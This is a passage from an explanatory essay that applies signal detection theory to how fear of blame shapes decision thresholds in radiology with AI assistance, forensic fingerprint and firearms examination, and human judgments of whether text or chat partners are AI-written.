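Fear of such jurors would therefore explain the extra false positives in the keep-or-delete experiment better than the extra false negatives. An "Abnormal" result on a permanent record gives a radiologist a strong reason to order the scan, but a "Normal" result is only a weak excuse for missing a cancer unless the jury also hears how rarely the AI is wrong.

Telling jurors the error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains this by saying that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic when they learn it makes mistakes. This makes sense for the 50% figure, since a radiologist who overrules a program that is wrong half the time seems less reckless.

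The 1% figure is harder to interpret, because jurors would need to know how common bleeds are to tell what it implies about the AI. If only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a useless program that calls every scan normal will also be wrong about just 1% of them. Jurors who don't know this could conclude that the bleed was very hard to see, since even a reliable program had missed it.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a later experiment that varied the radiologist's procedure. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain scan, but that the radiologist had reported no bleeding and the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a blood thinner. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with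 it. Jurors sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases after one reading and 52.9% after two.

The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist who had no AI in the earlier experiment. The radiologist made the same mistake with the same consequences in both versions, so the difference must come from how jurors viewed the procedure. They may have credited the radiologist for the extra effort, or for forming an independent opinion first. An experiment where the radiologist reads the scan twice, with the AI's result both times, could separate these explanations.

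Baird argues in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. Bernstein acknowledges in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that reading every scan twice takes more time, which each practice must weigh against the legal protection.

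The mock jurors each gave a verdict online after reading a short description, without hearing witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, so the experiments are better evidence about how people's sympathies shift than about how often a radiologist would lose in court. They also covered only misses, so they don't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed an AI's false alarm and ordered a harmful test.

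Patients seem to penalize radiologists for disagreeing with an AI only when the radiologist recommends less urgent testing. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having had a lung cancer scan. When the radiologist advised another scan in six months, average agreement was 4.57 out of 6 with no AI and 4.55 when the AI gave the same advice, but 4.01 when the AI recommended immediate tests. When the radiologist recommended immediate tests and the AI didn't, average agreement was 4.63.

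People were also less willing to recommend the radiologist who called for less testing than the AI did, giving an average of 6.47 out of 10 compared with 7.24 when no AI was involved. They didn't know whether the radiologist or the AI was right, so the radiologist's reputation would have suffered even if the AI had been wrong.

The 19% of patients who generally prefer to avoid medical intervention reacted differently, agreeing less with the radiologist who recommended more testing than the AI. A radiologist who seldom knows which kind of patient will read the report is still safer recommending the test.

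Experts can judge a doctor's response to AI advice much as laypeople do. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy and asked people to rate the doctor's decision on a seven-point scale. The raters included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the physicians' average rating was 6.03 for a doctor who accepted the advice and 5.31 for one who rejected it. American laypeople's averages were 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it got similar ratings. The case concerned treatment, not reading images, but it suggests that contradicting an AI is legally riskiest when its advice matches normal practice.

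Hindsight makes a miss look worse. Berlin observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality on an X-ray and can see it themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the radiologist who missed it. Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, tested whether hindsight might also bias expert witnesses. Twelve radiologists read 40 chest images, knowing only that the patients had a cough. Two weeks later they read the images again, after being told that all the patients were later found to have a tumor, and in which part of the lung.

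The radiologists located more nodules on the second reading, but they also raised more false alarms in the part of the lung they had been told about. An expert witness who knows where the tumor appeared could therefore honestly testify that it was visible all along, even though a radiologist without that knowledge might reasonably have missed it. A needless recall rarely gets this scrutiny, because a patient who turns out to be healthy has little reason to hire an expert.

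### Limits on recalls

Screening programs can counteract a low threshold by limiting how many women a radiologist can recall. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues tested strict limits in a laboratory. Five experienced radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least two months apart. Twenty of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The first time, the radiologists could recall as many women as they wanted. The second time the limit was 30, and the third time it was 20. Software kept a running count, and the radiologists could go back and change their decisions.

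The first three columns below give the medians reported by Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues. The d′ and c columns follow from the first two.

| Limit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Area under ROC curve | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 19% | 0.84 | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| 30 recalls (15%) | 65% | 8% | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| 20 recalls (10%) | 55% | 5% | 0.75 | 1.77 | 0.76 |

The radiologists' d′ hardly changed, which suggests that they simply became more reluctant to recall patients. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues describe the result as a decline in performance, and the area under the ROC curve did fall significantly.

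The rating method can explain the discrepancy. Radiologists rated their confidence only for women they recalled, so all the others were tied at the bottom of the scale. As the limit tightened, more women fell into that tie, which lowers the measured area even if the radiologist sees the images just as clearly. A hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a single point on the graph. Joining that point to the corners with straight lines gives an area of 0.75, the reported median.

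All five radiologists did the sessions in the same order, so they always worked under the strictest limit on their third look at the images. They might have done better by then from familiarity or worse from boredom. Still, each had fewer hits and fewer false alarms under the strictest limit than with no limit.

Whether such a limit does more good than harm depends on the base rate. In the test, the strictest limit caused about five more missed cancers and prevented about 25 false alarms, so it was worthwhile only if a miss was less than five times as bad as a false alarm. If the same rates applied to 1,000 women of whom four had cancer, the limit would cause one more miss and prevent about 139 false alarms. With no limit, these radiologists recalled a quarter of the women, far more than in normal practice, so a real program would have fewer false alarms to prevent.

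Data from actual screening also show a trade-off. RSNA's *Fewer Recalls Associated with Higher Rates of Interval Breast Cancers* describes an analysis of more than 5.1 million screening episodes at 84 British facilities. Lower recall rates were associated with more interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. Radiologists who have reached a recall limit must clear women they would otherwise have recalled, but they still face the penalty for missing a cancer.

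## Forensic examiners: when a wrong identification is the feared error

Fingerprint examiners worry more about false alarms, while radiologists worry more about misses. The signal examiners look for is that the same finger left two prints, so a false alarm is a false identification. A miss may let a guilty person go free, but usually nobody can prove that the examiner missed a match.

### How often examiners are wrong

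*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints. Each pair contained a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark that a finger leaves on an object, and a print from a known person. Examiners could answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", or reject the latent print as having no value for comparison.

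In one study, fingerprint examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of nonmatching pairs, a rate of 0.1%, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs. Five examiners made a false identification, while 85% made at least one false exclusion. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports a similar imbalance for palm prints, with 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions.

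The newest successor, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested 156 examiners on pairs from searches of the FBI's current database, which is so large that it can return very similar prints from the wrong people. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) counts 2,830 answers about matching pairs and 11,394 about nonmatching ones.

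| Answer | Matching pairs | Nonmatching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

If only "identification" counts as declaring a match, the hit rate is 62.6% and the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. Since z(0.626) is 0.32 and z(0.002) is −2.88, d′ is 3.20 and c is 1.28. The examiners were very good at telling the pairs apart and very reluctant to declare a match. With the same d′ and a neutral cut-off, they would have declared a match for about 95% of the matching pairs, but also for 5.5% of the nonmatching ones.

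The corresponding β is about 60. If matching and non-matching pairs were equally common, that cut-off would suit someone who thinks a false identification is 60 times as bad as a missed one. Because only one pair in five actually matched, the ratio falls to about 15, but nobody had told the examiners the proportion.

These figures are approximate. Leaving out the "no value" answers lowers c to about 1.1. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the typical examiner was even more cautious than the average suggests. The two curves also seem to differ in width. Thompson (2023) fitted a signal detection model to the 2011 results in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* and found that the curve for matching pairs was about one and a half times as wide as the curve for non-matching pairs.

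This caution makes an identification stronger evidence of a match. In Thompson's model, examiners identified a print only if its similarity was almost three standard deviations above the average for nonmatching pairs. At that threshold, an identification is about 500 times as likely for a matching pair as for a nonmatching one. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation cuts that ratio to about 250.

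### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed nearly 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image to the FBI. A database search listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible source, and FBI examiners identified the print as his. The FBI arrested him in May and held him for two weeks, until Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man.

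One false identification can damage an examiner's name, the laboratory's standing and the credibility of the profession. In the Mayfield case, court papers named the examiners, the FBI apologized, the government paid Mayfield $2 million, and the Justice Department's inspector general investigated the laboratory. An FBI committee then reviewed the scientific basis of fingerprint examination and recommended new research, including the 2011 accuracy test. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, lists high-profile misidentifications among the reasons for growing criticism of forensic comparison as a whole.

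False exclusions attract much less attention, even inside the laboratory. Professional guidelines at the time of the 2011 test required a second examiner to verify every identification but made verification optional for other answers. In that test, 65% of examiners said they were unaware of having made a false exclusion since their training. As in Prendergast's model of officials, examiners have little to fear from an error that nobody has to check for.

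Verification would catch most false identifications if the second examiner didn't know the first one's answer. No two examiners in either test made the same false identification, although 15% of the false exclusions in the newer test occurred more than once. But the second examiner often knows the first one's answer. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times as high when the second examiner worked blind. A colleague's signature without a blind check may therefore make an examiner feel safer about an identification while adding little reason to believe it.

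### Does fear of blame cause the caution?

No published study appears to show that the consequences of a public error cause examiners' high threshold. The Mayfield case can't settle the question because nobody had run a large accuracy test before 2004 for comparison. The examiners in the 2011 test knew their results would stay anonymous, so the test didn't threaten their reputations. Their caution must have come from habit, training or their own values.

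Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, looked directly for a link between examiners' fear of mistakes and their thresholds for identifying a match. They gave 56 examiners, all from different American laboratories, 14 matching pairs of prints on which earlier participants had disagreed. In two further comparisons, they revealed the latent print in 13 steps and asked for a decision at each step, to see how much detail an examiner needed. Afterwards the examiners rated how often they found their laboratory too punitive about false positives, feared for their professional reputation, or feared losing their job over a mistake.

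The answers to these questions were not notably related to the number of identifications. Examiners who reported more stress made slightly more identifications (r = 0.27, p = 0.047), as did those with a stronger dislike of uncertainty (r = 0.31, p = 0.019). If stress came mainly from fear of a false identification, the more stressed examiners should have made fewer identifications. Both results are fragile, because Aggadi and colleagues didn't correct for running several tests.

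The null result is weak evidence too. With 56 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.26 would not have been statistically significant. Fear may also be too common among examiners to show up in such a comparison, as Elmore suspected of radiologists. And because every pair matched, an examiner could have made many identifications through greater skill or a lower threshold.

Fingerprint examiners seem to be cautious from early in their careers. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* reports that new trainees, who had taken a five-week course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar nonmatching ones, but were more conservative. They may have learned that the profession condemns wrong identifications before they learned to recognize a match, although cautious people may also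 be more likely to choose the job.

Examiners openly endorse putting the avoidance of false identifications ahead of the avoidance of misses. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 183 forensic examiners estimated that false positives were rarer than false negatives, because their disciplines put more weight on avoiding false positives. In a separate exercise, fingerprint examiners and members of the public adjusted cut-offs while viewing the errors that would result, and the examiners chose more cautious settings. They may simply regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a missed lead, a view that someone with no career to protect could also hold.

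An experiment could tell a randomly chosen group of examiners that their supervisors would see any false identifications, while the others stayed anonymous. Random assignment would make the groups equally skilled on average, so even a difference on borderline matching pairs would be informative. The researchers would still need nonmatching pairs to check that the first group hadn't just worked harder.

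### "Inconclusive" as a safe answer

A judge who can only say yes or no has one cut-off. *How to make better forensic decisions* points out that examiners who can also say "inconclusive" have two. They report an identification if the evidence for a match is above the upper cut-off, an exclusion if it is below the lower one, and "inconclusive" if it is in between.

Suppose an examiner's penalty is 100 units for a false identification, 10 for a false exclusion, and 2 for an inconclusive answer, whatever the truth is. Let p be the probability that two samples come from the same source. An identification has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × 100, which is less than 2 only when p is above 98%. An exclusion has an expected penalty of p × 10, which is less than 2 only when p is below 20%. If inconclusive answers weren't allowed, the examiner would make an identification whenever p was above 91%.

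If supervisors rarely question inconclusive answers, the penalty for giving one might fall to half a unit. The examiner should then identify only when the probability that the samples share a source is above 99.5%, and exclude only when it is below 5%. If an inconclusive answer carries no penalty, the examiner should identify or exclude only when certain.

In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend "inconclusive" as a reasonable choice when the evidence doesn't justify the risk of a wrong conclusion. But an inconclusive answer, which protects the examiner from being proved wrong, may deprive the police of a lead or leave an innocent suspect under suspicion.

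One examiner in the 2011 test made no false exclusions but identified only 16% of the matching pairs and excluded only 5% of the nonmatching ones. Ulery and colleagues call this examiner accurate but ineffective. Individual examiners reached a definite conclusion on anywhere from 15% to 64% of the matching pairs. Those who reached more conclusions may have been more skilled or more willing to take risks.

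The same examiner can also call a pair of prints inconclusive on one occasion and reach a definite decision on another. In Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 72 examiners re-examined some of the pairs they had judged about seven months earlier. They repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive.

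### Three error rates from one test

A 2023 firearms test shows how much the scoring of these answers can matter. Collaborative Testing Services, a company that sells tests to forensic laboratories, sent examiners four bullets to compare with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from an obviously different type of firearm, and almost everyone eliminated it. For the other three, Scurich and Albright report 161 identifications, 272 eliminations and 407 inconclusive answers in total.

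| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not errors, but included in the total | 161 / 840 | 19% |
| Left out | 161 / 433 | 37% |
| Errors | 568 / 840 | 68% |

The company itself scored "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Its firearms tests normally produce error rates of 1% or less, so these figures don't represent the profession. The marks on the bullets were also clearer in some test kits than in others.

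Some of the false identifications came from examiners who assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Another examiner had planned to answer "inconclusive" but chose the nearest definite conclusion, mistakenly believing that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers. Examiners who are unsure can therefore make false identifications when "inconclusive" is unavailable or they think it is.

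How inconclusive answers are scored matters less when there are fewer of them. In a handwriting test, examiners wrongly attributed 114 of 3,713 nonmatching sets to the same writer, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka argues in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022) that inconclusive answers should be left out of the total, which would raise the rate to 3.6%. Counting them all as errors would raise it to 18%. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, who ran the test, respond that they treat such answers as neither errors nor correct decisions and that they report several rates.

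*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) names Arkes and Koehler as leading advocates of leaving inconclusive answers out of error rates. They use signal detection theory, in which an inconclusive answer means that the evidence fell between the examiner's two cut-offs. The answer makes no claim about the source, so it can't be false. Calling it an error requires judging what the examiner should have said, and knowing who left the print isn't enough to decide that. A smudged print may be the suspect's and still give an examiner no good reason to say so.

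Critics such as Dror and Scurich reply that an examiner can misjudge how much the evidence shows. If the marks clearly support an elimination, "inconclusive" is a mistake, and a scoring rule that ignores this mistake lets examiners improve their scores by answering "inconclusive" in hard cases. According to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Dror and Scurich proposed counting inconclusive answers as errors when they don't meet established criteria. Scurich and Albright acknowledge that the profession still lacks clear criteria for this.

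CSAFE, an American research center for forensic statistics, objects most to the first row of the table, which includes inconclusive answers in the total but never counts them as errors. It calls the resulting rates misleadingly low. But a court could reasonably want both the 19% and the 37%. The first correctly measures how often these examiners linked a nonmatching bullet to the gun, and the second measures how often they were wrong when they gave a definite answer about such a bullet.

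None of the three rates separates skill from caution. An examiner can lower the first just by answering "inconclusive" more often. Scurich and Albright recommend asking examiners to rate their confidence in every judgment, which would let researchers estimate how well examiners distinguish the pairs even if they are reluctant to commit to an answer.

### When most pairs match

The proportion of matching pairs also affects both kinds of error. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, asked 287 people to judge 100 pairs each, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. Half of the participants learned after each answer whether they were right. People missed more matches when matches were rare and made more false identifications when matches were common. Both effects appeared only with feedback and came mainly from a shift in the criterion.

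A follow-up study, *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022), compared novices with forensic science students and gave everyone feedback. Raising the share of matching pairs from 50% to 90% raised false identifications from 45% to 70% and reduced misses from 29% to 13%. Average c moved from −0.24 to −0.90. The students were slightly better than the novices at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but just as susceptible to the shift.

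Growns and colleagues think that examiners probably see many more matching pairs of prints than nonmatching ones in casework. If so, experience should make them readier to declare a match, while fear of a false identification makes them less ready. But Ulery and colleagues note that matches are far more common when the police already have a suspect than when a database search supplies the candidates.

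These experiments probably overstate the effect on professionals, who seldom learn whether they were right. The participants also had no "inconclusive" option and nothing to lose. They leaned towards "match" even when half the pairs matched, whereas the professionals in the accuracy tests leaned strongly the other way.

### Leaving the decision to the court

An examiner who declares an identification has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong is enough depends partly on how bad each error would be. Biedermann and colleagues have argued in a series of papers that weighing these errors goes beyond the examiner's scientific task. They favor having the examiner report only the strength of the evidence, as a likelihood ratio, and having the court combine it with the other evidence and decide what to do.

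An examiner might report that the observed similarity is 1,000 times as likely if the suspect left the print as if someone else did. If the other evidence makes it as likely as not that the suspect left the print, the report raises that probability to 99.9%. If the police found him by searching a million people who were all equally likely to have left it, the probability is only about 0.1%. The examiner's report is the same in both cases. A detective could also act on the report at a lower probability than a jury would need to convict.

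This division also prevents double counting of evidence. Suppose an examiner lowers the threshold for an identification after hearing that the suspect has confessed. Thompson shows that the examiner may then be right more often while the court becomes less accurate, because jurors hear about both the confession and the identification and treat them as independent.

One objection to the new reports is that jurors may not understand them. In Busey (2022), *Validating Conclusion Scales in the Forensic Sciences*, examiners distinguished "identification" from "extremely strong support for common source", but members of the public did not. The public also tended to give numerical statements less weight than categorical ones. *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* found that people gave less weight to fingerprint evidence when the examiner used weaker wording that was easier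 to justify scientifically. This could be a sensible response to a more modest claim, or a sign that jurors undervalue good evidence.

Another objection is that examiners may keep the same threshold when the wording of the conclusion changes. Busey had examiners judge 60 comparisons each and randomly varied the scale they used. Fingerprint examiners chose "extremely strong support" much less often than they chose "identification". They reserved the new phrase for the strongest evidence, although it was meant to be a more modest replacement.

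Likelihood ratios would have a similar problem if they came from an examiner's impression. A nervous examiner could report 100 instead of 1,000, and nobody could prove from one case that the lower figure was wrong. Aggadi and colleagues warn that personality could influence even quantitative ratios, and mention that many examiners are hostile to this kind of reporting. Most cases also end without a trial. Busey points out that a prosecutor or defense lawyer may then interpret the report, perhaps while negotiating a guilty plea, so no court weighs the losses.

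### Tests disguised as casework

In most proficiency tests, examiners know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may change their behavior and inflate their accuracy. The tests are also often easy, and Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier.

The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid the problem by hiding test cases among real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center's quality staff create samples and submit them the same way as ordinary evidence. The program covers fingerprints, firearms, drugs, toxicology and several other fields. It tests the whole process, from evidence handling to the examiner's final comparison.

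Over about two years, the staff placed 376 latent prints in 144 fingerprint cases, according to CSAFE (2025). Examiners judged over 92% of the prints good enough for a database search and only 1.6% to have no value for comparison. They made no false identifications but did make other kinds of error. The anonymous tests showed the same imbalance, but the numbers here are too small for a precise comparison. Even if examiners could have made a false identification on every one of the 376 prints, a true error rate of 0.5% would have had about a 15% chance of producing none.

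Blind tests could help show whether concern for reputation affects examiners' threshold for making an identification. A laboratory could give examiners the same pairs twice, once disguised as casework and once in an anonymous test, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If examiners made fewer identifications in the disguised cases, fear of a public error would be one explanation. Both conditions would need the same proportion of matching pairs and the same time limit, since either could also shift the threshold.

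## Experiments on telling AI from human

A fingerprint examiner's false identification can lead to an official inquiry, but in most experiments on AI detection a wrong answer has little or no consequence for the judge. The signal is again AI authorship, so a false alarm means mistaking a human for an AI. These experiments can show how well people tell AI from human and which answer they lean towards without a penalty, but not how a reputational penalty would affect their judgments.

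### Turing tests, old and new

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner contest, which was based on this idea and held in Boston in 1991. Ten members of the public each spent about seven minutes with each of six computer programs and two people. They ranked all eight from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

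Shieber counted eight times that the judges took a program for a human and three times that they took a human for a program. All three false alarms were about Cynthia Clay, who chatted about Shakespeare. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Five of the eight misses involved a program whose topic, "whimsical conversation", made its nonsense look deliberate.

In 60 verdicts on programs and 20 on people, the judges had a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.15 and a response bias (c) of −0.04, which is almost exactly neutral.

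But the scoring rules make that c hard to interpret. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were human and at least two were computers. Equipment failures had left exactly two humans in the contest, so a judge who followed the rules and rejected Clay (a false alarm) had to accept at least one program (a miss).

Modern versions of the Turing test often have the judge choose between one person and one program. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with both for five minutes and then decided which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23%. Participants were right only 27% of the time against GPT-4.5, which is worse than guessing, so they must have noticed some difference and misinterpreted it.

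In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the AI. They conclude that claims of AI passing the test are premature. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, so their result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-4.5.

A Finnish test also let judges answer "undecided". According to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they did so in 24% of 178 assessments made during 36 games, but in only three of the 36 final verdicts. Of the other final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong, so nearly all the judges committed to an answer even though they could hardly tell human from AI. Fingerprint examiners, who have more to lose, answer "inconclusive" much more often.

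### Choosing between two answers

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 3,824 human judges. They used answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short scene involving a situation such as a lie or a misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking. They kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't spot the AI by its mistakes.

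Each judge read one story and two answers to the same question, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Half the judges had to find the AI's answer and the other half the human's. Every judge made one choice, rated their confidence and explained their reasoning.

The table gives the reported d′ and the share of correct choices it implies. The true shares are probably slightly higher, because Zhao and colleagues used only eight judgments to calculate d′ for each pair of answers and applied a correction that pulls extreme scores towards zero.

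| | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| d′, find the AI | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| d′, find the human | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Implied share correct, find the AI | 75% | 65% |
| Implied share correct, find the human | 71% | 55% |

These d′ values are not directly comparable with those from tasks that show one item at a time, because having two items to compare makes the choice easier. The usual adjustment is to divide by √2, which reduces the 0.77 to 0.54.

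GPT-5's answers still contained plenty of clues to their source. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. It distinguished GPT-4's answers from people's with 98.3% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 92.5%. Many judges still relied on length, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, were not longer than people's. The clearest signs of GPT-5 were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors.

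The statistical model had an advantage over people because it learned from labelled examples, while each person saw one pair and got no feedback. But GPT-5 also did better than people as a judge, although the researchers didn't train it for the task. Its d′ was 2.09 at finding the AI and 2.01 at finding the human. It may have benefited from judging its own kind of writing, but its success suggests that a reader can find the clues without special training.

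These results don't show whether people are reluctant to say "AI", because judges choosing between two texts side by side don't need a cut-off for calling a text AI. A wrong choice is both a miss and a false alarm, so the penalty is the same whichever text the judge picks.

Zhao and colleagues report a criterion (c), but it measures a preference for the first or second answer. Their human judges had no such preference in the GPT-4 comparison. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to find the AI, it strongly preferred the first answer (c = −0.715). This preference isn't a bias towards labelling answers as AI-made, because the AI's answer came first only half of the time.

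People did better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human, although the two tasks should be equally hard because finding one identifies the other. A school may therefore get more accurate answers by asking "Which of these did a chatbot write?" than by asking "Which of these did a student write?" The wording seems to change which clues people use. In the GPT-5 comparison, judges who had to find the human were worse at matching clues to the right source.

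### Teammates who might be AI

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, asked participants to judge separately whether each chat partner was an AI or a human, which can reveal a bias toward one answer. They put 786 people into online groups of three for ten-minute text chats. The groups ranked survival items, discussed a dilemma about self-driving cars or invented a film plot. Some groups included one or two AI agents, but the participants didn't know that was possible.

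Afterwards, participants labelled each teammate "Human", "AI" or "Not sure", giving 1,572 verdicts.

| | Said "AI" | Said "Human" | Said "Not sure" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI teammates | 217 (31.7%) | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| Human teammates | 245 (27.6%) | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Yan and colleagues report a d′ of 0.117, which is not significantly different from zero, and a β of 1.065, which they describe as a slight tendency to say "human". A β of 1 is neutral, so 1.065 looks like almost no bias.

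The criterion c gives a very different impression. It is about 0.54, since z(0.317) is −0.48 and z(0.276) is −0.59. That is slightly further from neutral than the invented reluctant judge's 0.51. This calculation counts "not sure" as not saying "AI". Without those answers, the hit rate is 37.7%, the false-alarm rate is 33.1% and c is about 0.37, so people still leaned towards "human".

The two measures give different results because β is the ratio of the heights of the AI and human curves at the cut-off. If people can hardly tell AI from human, the curves almost coincide, so β is close to 1 wherever the cut-off is. Since ln β = d′ × c, the same c of 0.54 would give a β of 1.7 for a judge with a d′ of 1 and about 5 for a judge with a d′ of 3. A β near 1 therefore can't show that judges close to chance are unbiased.

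The large c doesn't show that people feared making false accusations either. If AI and human teammates had been equally common, a c of 0.54 would have been ideal for someone with this d′ who thought a false alarm was just 6.5% worse than a miss. Base rates could also explain the large c, since 56% of the teammates were human. Someone who knew this and only wanted to be right should have labeled only about 2% of the AI teammates "AI". The participants hadn't been warned about AI and probably expected even more humans, as truth-default theory would predict.

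Before giving their verdicts, participants rated how human each teammate seemed on a seven-point scale. AIs averaged 5.10 and humans 5.40, a gap of only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The ratings therefore give little evidence that people recognized the AIs but hesitated to say so, although someone reluctant to accuse a teammate might also have rated that teammate generously.

As in the Strange Stories experiment, people overlooked useful clues. A statistical model based on features of the chat identified the AI in 95% of groups with two humans and one AI. People were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, even though the AIs were, if anything, slower than the humans.

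### Leans in both directions

Other experiments also find a lean towards "human". In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 785 people each looked at 30 posts, including news and social media posts, and rated how likely it was that an AI had made each one. The average d′ was 1.64, which would make a judge with a neutral cut-off right 79% of the time, though Shen and colleagues call it slightly better than guessing. Participants leaned towards "human", especially for social media posts.

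In Shen and colleagues' experiment, participants' d′ was only 0.87 for social media posts with text alone but 2.83 for posts with text and images. The main clue was a mismatch between the text and the image. The task may have been easier than detecting AI posts in real life, because the researchers generated the AI posts with automatic tools, while a careful forger could check that the text and image match.

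In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants rated 16 short self-descriptions, half of them AI-generated, on a five-point scale. They called 53.8% "likely" or "definitely" human-written. They called fewer than 46.2% AI-generated, because the remaining answers included "not sure".

A 2023 University of Adelaide thesis, *Can Psychology Students and Researchers Distinguish between an AI-generated and a Human-authored*, shows that the sign of c can cause confusion. Participants called 157 of 331 AI abstracts and 143 of 332 human ones "AI". The thesis reports a c of 0.12 and describes it as a slight lean towards "AI". But participants answered "AI" only 300 times out of 663, so they leaned slightly towards "human".

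In two other studies, people leaned towards answering "AI". In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people listened to spoken dialogues and decided whether they were hearing a human or a machine. They correctly identified 83.6% of the dialogues with a machine but 70.3% of those between humans. In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer's *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), people with little experience of AI writing called 56.7% of AI articles and 51.7% of human ones "AI".

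The table shows d′ and c for the experiments that asked for separate verdicts and provide both error rates.

| Task | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chats in 1991 (Shieber) | 87% | 15% | 2.15 | −0.04 |
| Group chats without a warning (Yan and colleagues) | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | +0.54 |
| Psychology abstracts (Adelaide thesis) | 47% | 43% | 0.11 | +0.12 |
| Articles, inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
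| Articles, frequent users of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 3% | 3.29 | +0.19 |
| Spoken dialogues (*Human or Machine?*) | 84% | 30% | 1.51 | −0.22 |

Every c is within about 0.2 of neutral except in the group chats, where nobody had mentioned AI. So people don't seem strongly reluctant in general to say "AI" when they know they are looking for it and an accusation harms nobody. The comparison is rough because the samples ranged from four inexperienced readers to hundreds of participants, and the items and AI models differed.

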